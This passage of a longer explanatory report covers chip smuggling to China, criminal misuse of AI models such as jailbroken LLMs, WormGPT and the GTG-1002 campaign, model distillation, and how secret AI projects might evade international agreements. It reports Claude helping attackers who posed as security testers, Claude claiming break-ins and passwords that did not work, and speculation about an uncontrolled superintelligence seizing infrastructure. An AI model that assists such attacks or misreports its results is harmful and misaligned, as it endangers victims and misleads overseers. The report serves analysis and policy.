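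Their other clues were weaker. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that some listings were probably fake. They also noted that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than local demand seemed to explain. But Nvidia assigns revenue by where it sends the bill, and has said that it ships very few products to Singapore.

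Forecasting smuggling was even harder. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a median forecast of 12,500 chips smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year was eleven times as high.

### A warehouse of dummy servers

The Supermicro case is the largest that prosecutors have brought. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* says the scheme began around October 2023. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports the prosecutors' claim that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many were then sent to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion,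 allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

Journalists and researchers had general clues from 2024. Chinese websites were advertising Supermicro servers, and a smuggler told The Information, a technology news site, that he got chips through contacts at Dell and Supermicro. These clues suggested that someone was diverting Supermicro's products but did not identify the buyer in Southeast Asia.

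The US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, identified the buyer and put a hold on shipments to it long before prosecutors made their allegations public. The size of the orders was also a clue. According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the servers would have needed up to about 140 megawatts, or somewhat less because newer chips are more efficient. Anyone who knew the size of the orders could have asked where the buyer's data centres were.

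In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun had helped fill the warehouse with thousands of dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

Prosecutors charged Sun and two others in March 2026, about 29 months after the scheme began. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the third defendant is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

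An inspection can also fail to detect smuggling when the chips are real. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold about 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips went to the buyer in China some weeks later. A single visit only shows where chips are on that day, and a buyer who expects the visit can plan around it.

### What Nvidia and China say

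Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

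Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He blames resellers further down the supply chain. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after being blocked from some inspections, but Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating. Huang's assurances about Megaspeed carry less weight because he had a personal relationship with one of its executives and did not tell Nvidia's board, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

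Grunewald and Fist point out that the law gives exporters little reason to investigate their customers. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so learning more can increase its legal risk.

The Chinese government objects to the controls, which it regards as an abuse of national security arguments to hold back China's development. It also distrusts the proposed remedy, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips sold in China contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that they did. US officials can do little to investigate inside China. According to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly restrict them.

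### The phone that revealed a factory's progress

Counting production works only if outsiders know what each factory can make. In 2020, the United States cut off Huawei, a Chinese technology company, from the chipmaker TSMC. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who made its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, bought one and published its findings within about a week.

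In a teardown, engineers open the chip and photograph its layers under an electron microscope. They measure the spacing of the transistors and wires, then compare the pattern with those of known factories. TechInsights concluded that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made the processor with a "7-nanometre" process, a generation of manufacturing that TSMC had first used about five years earlier.

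Outsiders had seen an earlier sign in July 2022, when TechInsights reported finding a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. It believed the chip had been on sale for about a year. The phone showed that SMIC could now make a much more complicated chip for a mass-market product. But a teardown cannot show how many chips a factory makes or how many it has to throw away. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence of large-scale production.

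Later teardowns have corrected both overestimates and underestimates of SMIC's progress. When Huawei released a laptop with a 5-nanometre processor in late 2023, some observers thought SMIC had advanced again, but TechInsights found that TSMC had made the chip in 2020, before the cut-off took effect. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with a denser process than before, but one that still did not match TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

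A teardown also exposed a different kind of evasion in October 2024, when researchers found a TSMC-made component inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC knew how many of these components it had made but was wrong about who would use them. According to a 2026 report from the US House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party), TSMC had made nearly three million for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which diverted them to Huawei.

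### The lithography prototype

TechInsights could buy the phone in a shop, but a machine in a closed laboratory is much harder to examine. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an EUV machine.

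The team had reportedly finished the prototype in early 2025, so it had gone unreported for most of a year. The effort behind it had lasted about six years. Reuters' sources said the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The official target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Recruitment was one of the few signs that people outside the laboratory might have noticed. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. But former ASML employees have many ordinary reasons to move to Chinese companies, so without an insider it would have been hard to infer from their departures that anyone was building a machine.

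The report relied on unnamed people, so other researchers cannot repeat it as they could a teardown. But it came early enough to be useful, because ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and a Chinese team copying a known design may take less time but still has years of work ahead.

The House committee's 2026 report still describes China as unable to make 5-nanometre chips at scale. It also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories were using second-hand parts and outside engineers to improve older ASML machines enough to make 7-nanometre chips. These upgrades could raise China's output sooner than the prototype does, and might be harder to notice because the machines are already in place.

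### Can a chip prove where it is?

Grunewald and Fist recommend that exported chips be able to prove that they are not in China. One way to do this is to send the chip a message from a trusted computer nearby and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = ½ × speed of light × time to reply.

If a chip's reply reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland Southeast Asia is well within that distance, but the Chinese island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Dummy servers could not reply, but each chip would need its own secret key to stop another computer from replying for it.

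A slow or missing reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the chip may be broken or switched off. Ordinary faults would tend to affect a few chips at a time, so there would be much more reason to investigate if thousands of chips from one order stopped replying at once.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not made such checks compulsory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way of detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to do so.

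That version doesn't require timing signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could accept periodic inspections instead, and that the bill doesn't require them to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support the concern.

The industry has disagreed about whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could build the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

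On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for US government audits. Megaspeed was this kind of customer. But Nvidia would control the tool that would reveal diversion of its own products, so outside auditors would need to test it.

None of these checks would find chips that smugglers have already taken to China and kept offline. They would also miss Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad. Such renting has generally been legal, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. A location check would correctly place them in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that begins to restrict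 such remote access, and enforcing it will require knowing who is using a chip as well as where it is.

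## Criminal groups and AI: what providers and investigators can see

Most criminals who use AI can open an account with an AI company, so they don't need to smuggle chips or build a data centre. The company then has a record of what they asked for. A criminal can avoid leaving that record by running an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators then have to rely on what criminals advertise, what they say to each other and what they do to their victims.

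### What criminals do with AI

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the European police agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, describes fraud networks that use AI to personalise messages, help with coding and write scripts for call-centre staff. Voice chatbots screen large numbers of potential victims before a person takes over. Criminals also sell language models on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. According to Europol, sellers build or adapt these models to work without the safety filters of commercial products. It adds that fraudsters "frequently rely on public, jailbroken LLMs", meaning ordinary language models whose restrictions users have bypassed.

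Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has reported similar findings. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for it, but seemed unable to write the encryption without help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

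No criminal group is known to have trained a frontier model, meaning one that rivals the most capable models of its time. Even a data centre far smaller than the largest costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a gang that can subscribe to a leading model has little reason to spend that much.

### The WormGPT false alarm

In mid-2023 a seller on a hacking forum began to advertise WormGPT as a model made for crime. It was reportedly an adapted version of GPT-J, an open-weight model that volunteer researchers had released in 2021. The advertisement could therefore have misled readers into thinking that criminals had started to develop their own AI.

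The seller closed WormGPT that August, but others reused the name. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two later WormGPT products. Its researchers extracted the chatbots' hidden instructions and concluded that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI.

The advertisements were good evidence that criminals wanted an unrestricted model, but very weak evidence that anyone could build one. Sellers in these markets have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the buyers they cheat can hardly sue. What a provider can see also depends on which model the seller uses and where it runs. xAI could see the requests that reached Grok and cut off the account behind them, but Mistral would have no record of requests if the seller ran Mixtral on a private server.

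### How a provider notices an account

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can record its customers' requests, the model's answers, payment details and internet addresses. Nobody outside Aum Shinrikyo had such a complete view of its work, since each supplier saw only its own orders. But the AI company may have many accounts, and it is hard to know which ones to examine.

The cases below come from the August 2025 report and from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

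| Operation | First clue | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers, October 2024 | Internet addresses and domains that security companies had already published | Anthropic's systems banned two of four new accounts at once, and the group abandoned the others without making a request |
| North Koreans using false identities to get remote technology jobs | Public reporting, then information that other organisations shared privately | Workers already held jobs |
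| A Russian-speaking malware developer | An automated tool that analyses how people use Claude | Samples reached a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code |
| Extortion of organisations in several sectors, mid-2025 | Investigators searching without a specific alert | At least 17 possible victims in a month |
| Chinese hackers attacking Vietnamese infrastructure | Investigators searching without a specific alert | A nine-month campaign that appears to have breached major telecommunications companies |
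| GTG-1002, a state-linked espionage campaign, September 2025 | The sustained nature of the attack | About 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins |

Anthropic caught the first group before it had done anything, because other companies had published its addresses. In most of the other cases, the users had to do something suspicious first, so detection took longer.

The extortion case shows why suspicious behaviour is hard to recognise. A criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer, to find vulnerable organisations, break in and sort the stolen files. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and the criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and more than $500,000. The possible victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal told Claude that this was authorised security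 testing, and real security testers use many of the same commands.

Anthropic began building an automated detector for this kind of activity only after finding the case. Similarly, anti-doping laboratories could not test for the steroid THG until someone sent them a syringe containing it.

### The GTG-1002 dispute

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The operators targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They posed as employees of security firms and gave Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

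Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, often several a second. That rate is strong evidence of automation, because no person can type that fast, but it is not evidence of who was responsible.

The records also exaggerated the attackers' success, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic therefore could not rely on a count of the break-ins Claude reported. It says its investigators validated a handful of them.

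Outsiders had much less to examine. Investigators of a cyberattack usually publish technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, so that other organisations can check their own systems for signs of the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic's report included none, so other organisations could not tell whether they had also been victims. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called the account "made up", while others thought it overstated.

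*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* sets out more specific objections. Independent researchers had found that AI agents still needed human help with tasks that had many steps, and that they automated attacks little better than older hacking tools did. These objections concern the agents of late 2025 and are a poor guide to what later ones can do. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

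MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists the campaign in its widely used catalogue of attacks as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* and describes the attacker as "likely China nexus". MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from published reports, so the entry should not count as a second source.

Anthropic is well placed to know how many requests it received and how quickly they came, but less well placed to know who sent them. Its public report gives readers little with which to check the attribution. The company also benefits from appearing capable and vigilant, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that it invented the campaign.

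### A stolen account in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and gained access to airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into a software company and obtained data from about 200 of its customers.

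In one of these operations, the attackers used AI agents to do nearly all the work and gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

The attackers also stole victims' API keys, the codes that let a company's software send requests to an AI model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would initially have pointed to the victim company that owned the key. Account records are therefore good evidence of what someone asked a model to do, but weaker evidence of who that person was.

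Europol's assessment, published more than four months earlier, also describes ShinyHunters and says the group took more than a billion customer records in a campaign that began in May 2025. This independently supports Anthropic's description of the group and its methods, but not its claims about how the group used Claude. CyberScoop (2026) covered Anthropic's findings, but that coverage does not independently confirm them.

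The same report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic says that Microsoft had described one of the operation's methods, an attack on hotel wifi systems, in July 2026. So two companies with different customers appear to have observed parts of the same activity.

It is harder to tell whether criminals' use of AI is becoming more dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study to 56 percent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common such users are or how many escaped notice.

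The scores showed that counting hacking techniques is a poor way to find the most dangerous users. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

### What forums and victims add

Criminal markets show information that no AI company can see, including prices, reputations and demand. The British ransomware seller had been advertising on several forums since at least January 2025, seven months before Anthropic published the case. Anyone watching those forums could have seen the product, but probably wouldn't have known that Claude had written much of it.

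Investigators also have to keep tracking down sellers who move. Europol reports that users move quickly when police or administrators close a market. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July 2025 with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. Other criminals are moving to smaller, invitation-only forums.

The most capable ransomware groups may hardly appear in these markets. Europol describes closed groups whose members have worked together for years, write their own malware and run much of their own equipment. They buy little from other criminals, so they are less likely to turn up in data that police seize or rivals leak. When a group's data does leak, it can still reveal a lot. The BlackBasta gang's internal chat logs, leaked in 2025, included victims' passwords and templates for fraudulent messages.

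Victims have the best evidence of the harm. Their computers may show when attackers got in, how they moved around and which files they took, but rarely whether a person or an AI system was giving the commands. GTG-1002, for example, relied mostly on standard open-source tools that human attackers also use.

Speed is a possible sign of AI use. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But people using ordinary scripts can also work quickly, so speed alone is fairly weak evidence. Technical skill has also become a worse clue to the attacker's identity because, as Anthropic notes, lone criminals can now run operations that once needed a team of specialists.

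Combining the sources works better than relying on any one of them. In the case of the Russian-speaking developer, Anthropic matched code Claude had written with samples on a public scanning site, which suggested that someone was using the malware. Police often have to make such connections later and across borders. Europol complains that by the time investigators ask a company for data, the company has often deleted it.

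### Copying a model by asking it questions

Some users want to copy the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, and to the competitor it may look like ordinary heavy use.

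The House Select Committee on the CCP's 2026 report collected complaints from three American companies. OpenAI said in February that most of the covert copying it had observed appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to copy its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Not all of the attempts came from China.

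Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which would be normal for a business customer, so the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together. Anthropic said it had linked them through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

False alarms are a danger because many people in China use American models through resellers. The committee found one reseller that claimed over 20,000 customers, and shopping sites where vendors openly sold access to Claude. Using a reseller is therefore weak evidence of copying. Thousands of accounts sending similar questions designed to draw out a model's reasoning would be much stronger evidence.

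For an earlier investigation published by the committee in April 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of its own models. DeepSeek gave a different explanation that September, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers said that web pages in R1's training data included text written by OpenAI's models, but that R1 had not learned by copying those models' reasoning.

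That is a reasonable explanation for familiar phrases, since the web now contains a lot of AI-generated text. It would not explain a large network of fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic has traced them correctly. Outsiders cannot check the tracing without the account records, and the three American companies compete with the firms they accuse.

Anthropic's September 2026 report again named Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic says it found misuse of its most capable class of models in only one of the cases it reported, which was a case of copying. The House committee wants the government to treat such copying as industrial espionage but concedes that existing law does not always clearly cover the newer kinds of evasion it describes.

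### When there is no account

When a criminal runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the requests and answers stay on that computer, so the developer cannot search them or ban the user. A website may record who downloaded the model, but most downloaders have lawful reasons, and anyone can pass on a copy.

A gang that only wants to write fraudulent messages needs too little hardware for outsiders to notice. A criminal who rents a server leaves payment records with the hosting company, but the company does not normally monitor what its customers' software is doing. Investigators therefore have to rely on forums, victims, informants and any computers they can seize.

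Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. This makes its figures hard to interpret, because a fall in bans could mean that fewer criminals are using AI or that more have moved to models nobody monitors. Careful criminals have the most reason to move, so the criminals that providers catch are probably more careless than most. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates, for instance, exposed the address of his own server. Many criminals still use commercial models, which are easier to set up and usually more capable than open-weight models of the same period.

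### Could a drug cartel build a superintelligence?

All these criminals used models that someone else had trained. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A reader of one of their posts asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligence in secret.

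The reader argued that cartels have plenty of money, already take an interest in unusual weapons and have survived long efforts to destroy them. A ban would leave many AI chips without a legal use, and a surprising number of researchers might defect to anyone who let them continue. A cartel would also be more tempted to develop AI if everyone else had stopped, because success could give it a decisive advantage. The only alternative the reader could see was to recognise cartels as something like states and persuade them to join the agreement, which the reader thought was a lot to ask.

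One of the agreement's authors called the problem "non-trivial" but disputed several of these points. Under the proposal, owners could keep using their chips to run existing models if they accepted monitoring, so a large legal market for chips would remain. Governments would try to keep chips away from cartels, much as they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction. The author also thought few people know how to develop frontier AI, and that social pressure and government action would stop most of them from joining a criminal group.

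The smuggling of AI chips into China is a reason to doubt controls, but Chinese buyers could install those chips in a country with abundant electricity, many engineers and a government that allowed their sale. A cartel would have to power and cool its chips in a building that foreign satellites could see, and MIRI's proposal would allow governments to destroy that building as a last resort.

Criminals now prefer renting models to building them, but this is only weak evidence of what they would do under a ban. They can currently buy access to models that improve every few months, whereas a ban would leave them with the existing ones. A cartel that wanted something better might then have a reason to build it.

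Money would not be enough, though. Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion and its own scientists, and its biological weapons still failed. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether skilled researchers would join. Its reliance on social pressure seems somewhat optimistic, since several of He Jiankui's colleagues disapproved of his plan to edit embryos and still told no one in authority. MIRI also accepts that controls on research would become harder to enforce if AI systems could do much of the research. A cartel would then need fewer recruits, so fewer people might report it.

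## Could a secret AI project survive an international agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit the development of advanced AI and one of them cheated, the cheating government could order its utilities, police and chip companies to keep quiet, which no drug cartel can do. But it would also have to deceive another great power with spy satellites, a right to inspect and good reason to look. No two governments have made such an agreement, so the evidence consists of proposals, forecasts and the record of other secret programmes.

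The proposals differ in how much AI development they would allow. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes a less strict plan. In it, the two governments move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI together. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

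### Following chips, buildings and people

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement. Three use hardware inside AI chips or attached to them, and the other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The hardware can show what a declared chip is doing, but finding undeclared chips depends mainly on records, inspectors and informants.

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips rather than data centres. The sponsor of a secret project could combine many separate clusters of 5,000 chips, and the world already has about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which could hold such a cluster. A search for suspicious buildings would turn up too many candidates. Chip tracking starts at the factory and follows each chip through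 every sale.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few factories can make them. MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras, count components at each stage of production and make sure that factories destroy defective parts. Without that last check, a factory could record a working chip as scrap and remove it from the accounts.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that most of these chips sit in enormous data centres and that governments could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But the smuggling cases showed that such records can be wrong about who ends up with the chips. For chips made in China, the records would also belong to companies that the suspected government controls.

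The people who could work on a secret project offer a separate way to detect it. MIRI proposes placing American and Chinese auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, to confirm that staff have moved to permitted work. The United States already stations two government inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Inspectors could also interview researchers and repair staff, and governments could reward anyone who reported a hidden site.

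These proposals have much in common, partly because the same people worked on several of them. Scher and Thiergart work at MIRI, which is also one of about two dozen affiliations listed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The similarity between the proposals shows that specialists find the approach plausible, but it can't replace a test against a government that is trying to cheat.

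### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. It also models a scenario in which the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, while the United States enforces the rules competently. It estimates an 80 percent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute this way. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

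The estimate includes only what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American analysts might still have strong suspicions. The median also does not account for the chance that outsiders discover the project later.

A MIRI researcher offers a lower figure for MIRI's own treaty. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but warns that "nobody knows". Some would be AI chips that owners hid beforehand, and others might be gaming processors bought in bulk and modified.

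The table shows each figure as a share of 200 million H100-equivalents, the world total that the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. The shares are only approximate because the estimates refer to different dates and agreements.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.005% to 0.25% |
| Plan A's story of a secret Chinese project | 500,000 | 0.25% |
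| Plan A's median, before later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Plan A's 80 percent range | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Everything left if governments locate 98.5 percent | 3 million | 1.5% |

These shares are small mainly because the scenario expects the world to have so many chips by 2029, but the amounts of compute are large by today's standards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates that both put China's entire compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 already provide more compute than the scenario's secret project has.

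Locating 98.5 percent would also be a big improvement on what outsiders can do now. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain untraced, and governments would have to cut that number to about 300,000 to reach 98.5 percent. This is possible because governments could demand sales records that researchers can't see, but nobody has shown that the records are good enough.

### Would a quarter of one percent matter?

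In the scenario, the secret project has 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent. According to the AI Futures Project, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development, so the secret project has about one two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else devotes to research.

A reader of the scenario asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do what companies in an open race would do in about one. The reply was that compute drives most of the progress. *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, an online discussion of the scenario, gives the project about thirty times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If progress were proportional to compute, one year's work would take about thirty years. The scenario's estimate is shorter, at somewhat more than a decade, and a secret project could save time by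 using methods that others had published.

They estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is their term for AI at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all mental work. They put the chance that the deal itself will collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 percent. The history of arms control gives some support for that worry. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years.

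Whether 0.25 percent is enough depends on what makes a secret project dangerous. If the danger is that one country overtakes another, the share matters most. Under Plan A, other countries would have far more chips, as well as permitted AI systems almost as capable as the best human experts, so a small secret project would struggle to get ahead. But according to the scenario, the same project would be more worrying under a complete halt, because even 100,000 chips could give it a lead if everyone else had stopped.

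If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, the size of everyone else's chip stock offers much less protection. The risk then depends on whether 500,000 H100-equivalents are enough to build such a system. By one common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about as many calculations per second as a single H100. If so, the hidden chips could run hundreds of thousands of human-level minds, provided someone found software as efficient as a brain. Nobody knows how close researchers are to such software, so the estimate of a decade is less certain than the count of chips.

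A critic of Plan A adds that a world full of robots and legal data centres would give a secretly built superintelligence more to seize. In a world that had dismantled its chip factories, the superintelligence would first have to build an industrial base, which outsiders would probably notice. Plan A and the critic disagree about which kind of agreement makes cheating more dangerous, and neither has strong evidence.

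### Staying hidden for a decade

A ten-year project has to escape discovery every year. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a project split across many sites, with years in place of sites and the same chance of discovery in each year.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |

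Slowing a secret project down is almost as useful as searching harder for it. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of detecting a project each year, they would probably catch one that took ten years, but one that took three years would have about an even chance of finishing before they found it.

A long project's odds of staying secret are probably somewhat better than the last column suggests. A project that has survived five years is likely to be one of the better-hidden ones, so its chance of discovery may be lower in the sixth year than in the first.

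MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a project that spreads its training across many sites, and concludes that a combination of detection methods would make lasting secrecy "highly unlikely". The reasoning is sound if one method can fail without the others failing too. But "highly unlikely" is a judgement, since no inspectors have ever searched for such a project.

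Detection by informants is the hardest kind to quantify. If 30,000 people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme during the seventeen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the programme produced one senior defector in about half a million person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have only a 2 percent chance of producing one in ten years. A rate based on a single case is unreliable. Soviet scientists could also rarely travel, whereas a modern defector could send a message from a phone and collect a large reward. Still, the Soviet record is a good reason not to assume that a large staff guarantees a leak.

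The AI Futures Project expects detection to improve as lie detectors get better and as AI systems become able to audit secret material without revealing it. In its scenario, each government is very confident by 2040 that the other has no secret project. That confidence depends on inventions that may not arrive. Even a lie detector that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest people would flag 50 out of 5,000 honest researchers.

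### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every five months would be slightly more than a fivefold fall a year, so a sixfold fall a year is a pessimistic case just outside that range.

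The time until a project can manage with fewer chips is

years = log(reduction in chips) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed).

| Yearly fall | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 | From 100,000 chips to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to hide from satellites, while one with 1,000 looks like many ordinary buildings. At the threefold rate, a project that first needed the larger site would need only the smaller one in a little over four years, well before Plan A ends. Astral Codex Ten accepts that an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few such computers.

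Hidden chips also wear out, but not fast enough to offset better algorithms. One reader of the scenario thought most would fail within about five years, though MIRI knows of no good estimate. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about a third would still work after five years. Over the same period, algorithms improving threefold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 243.

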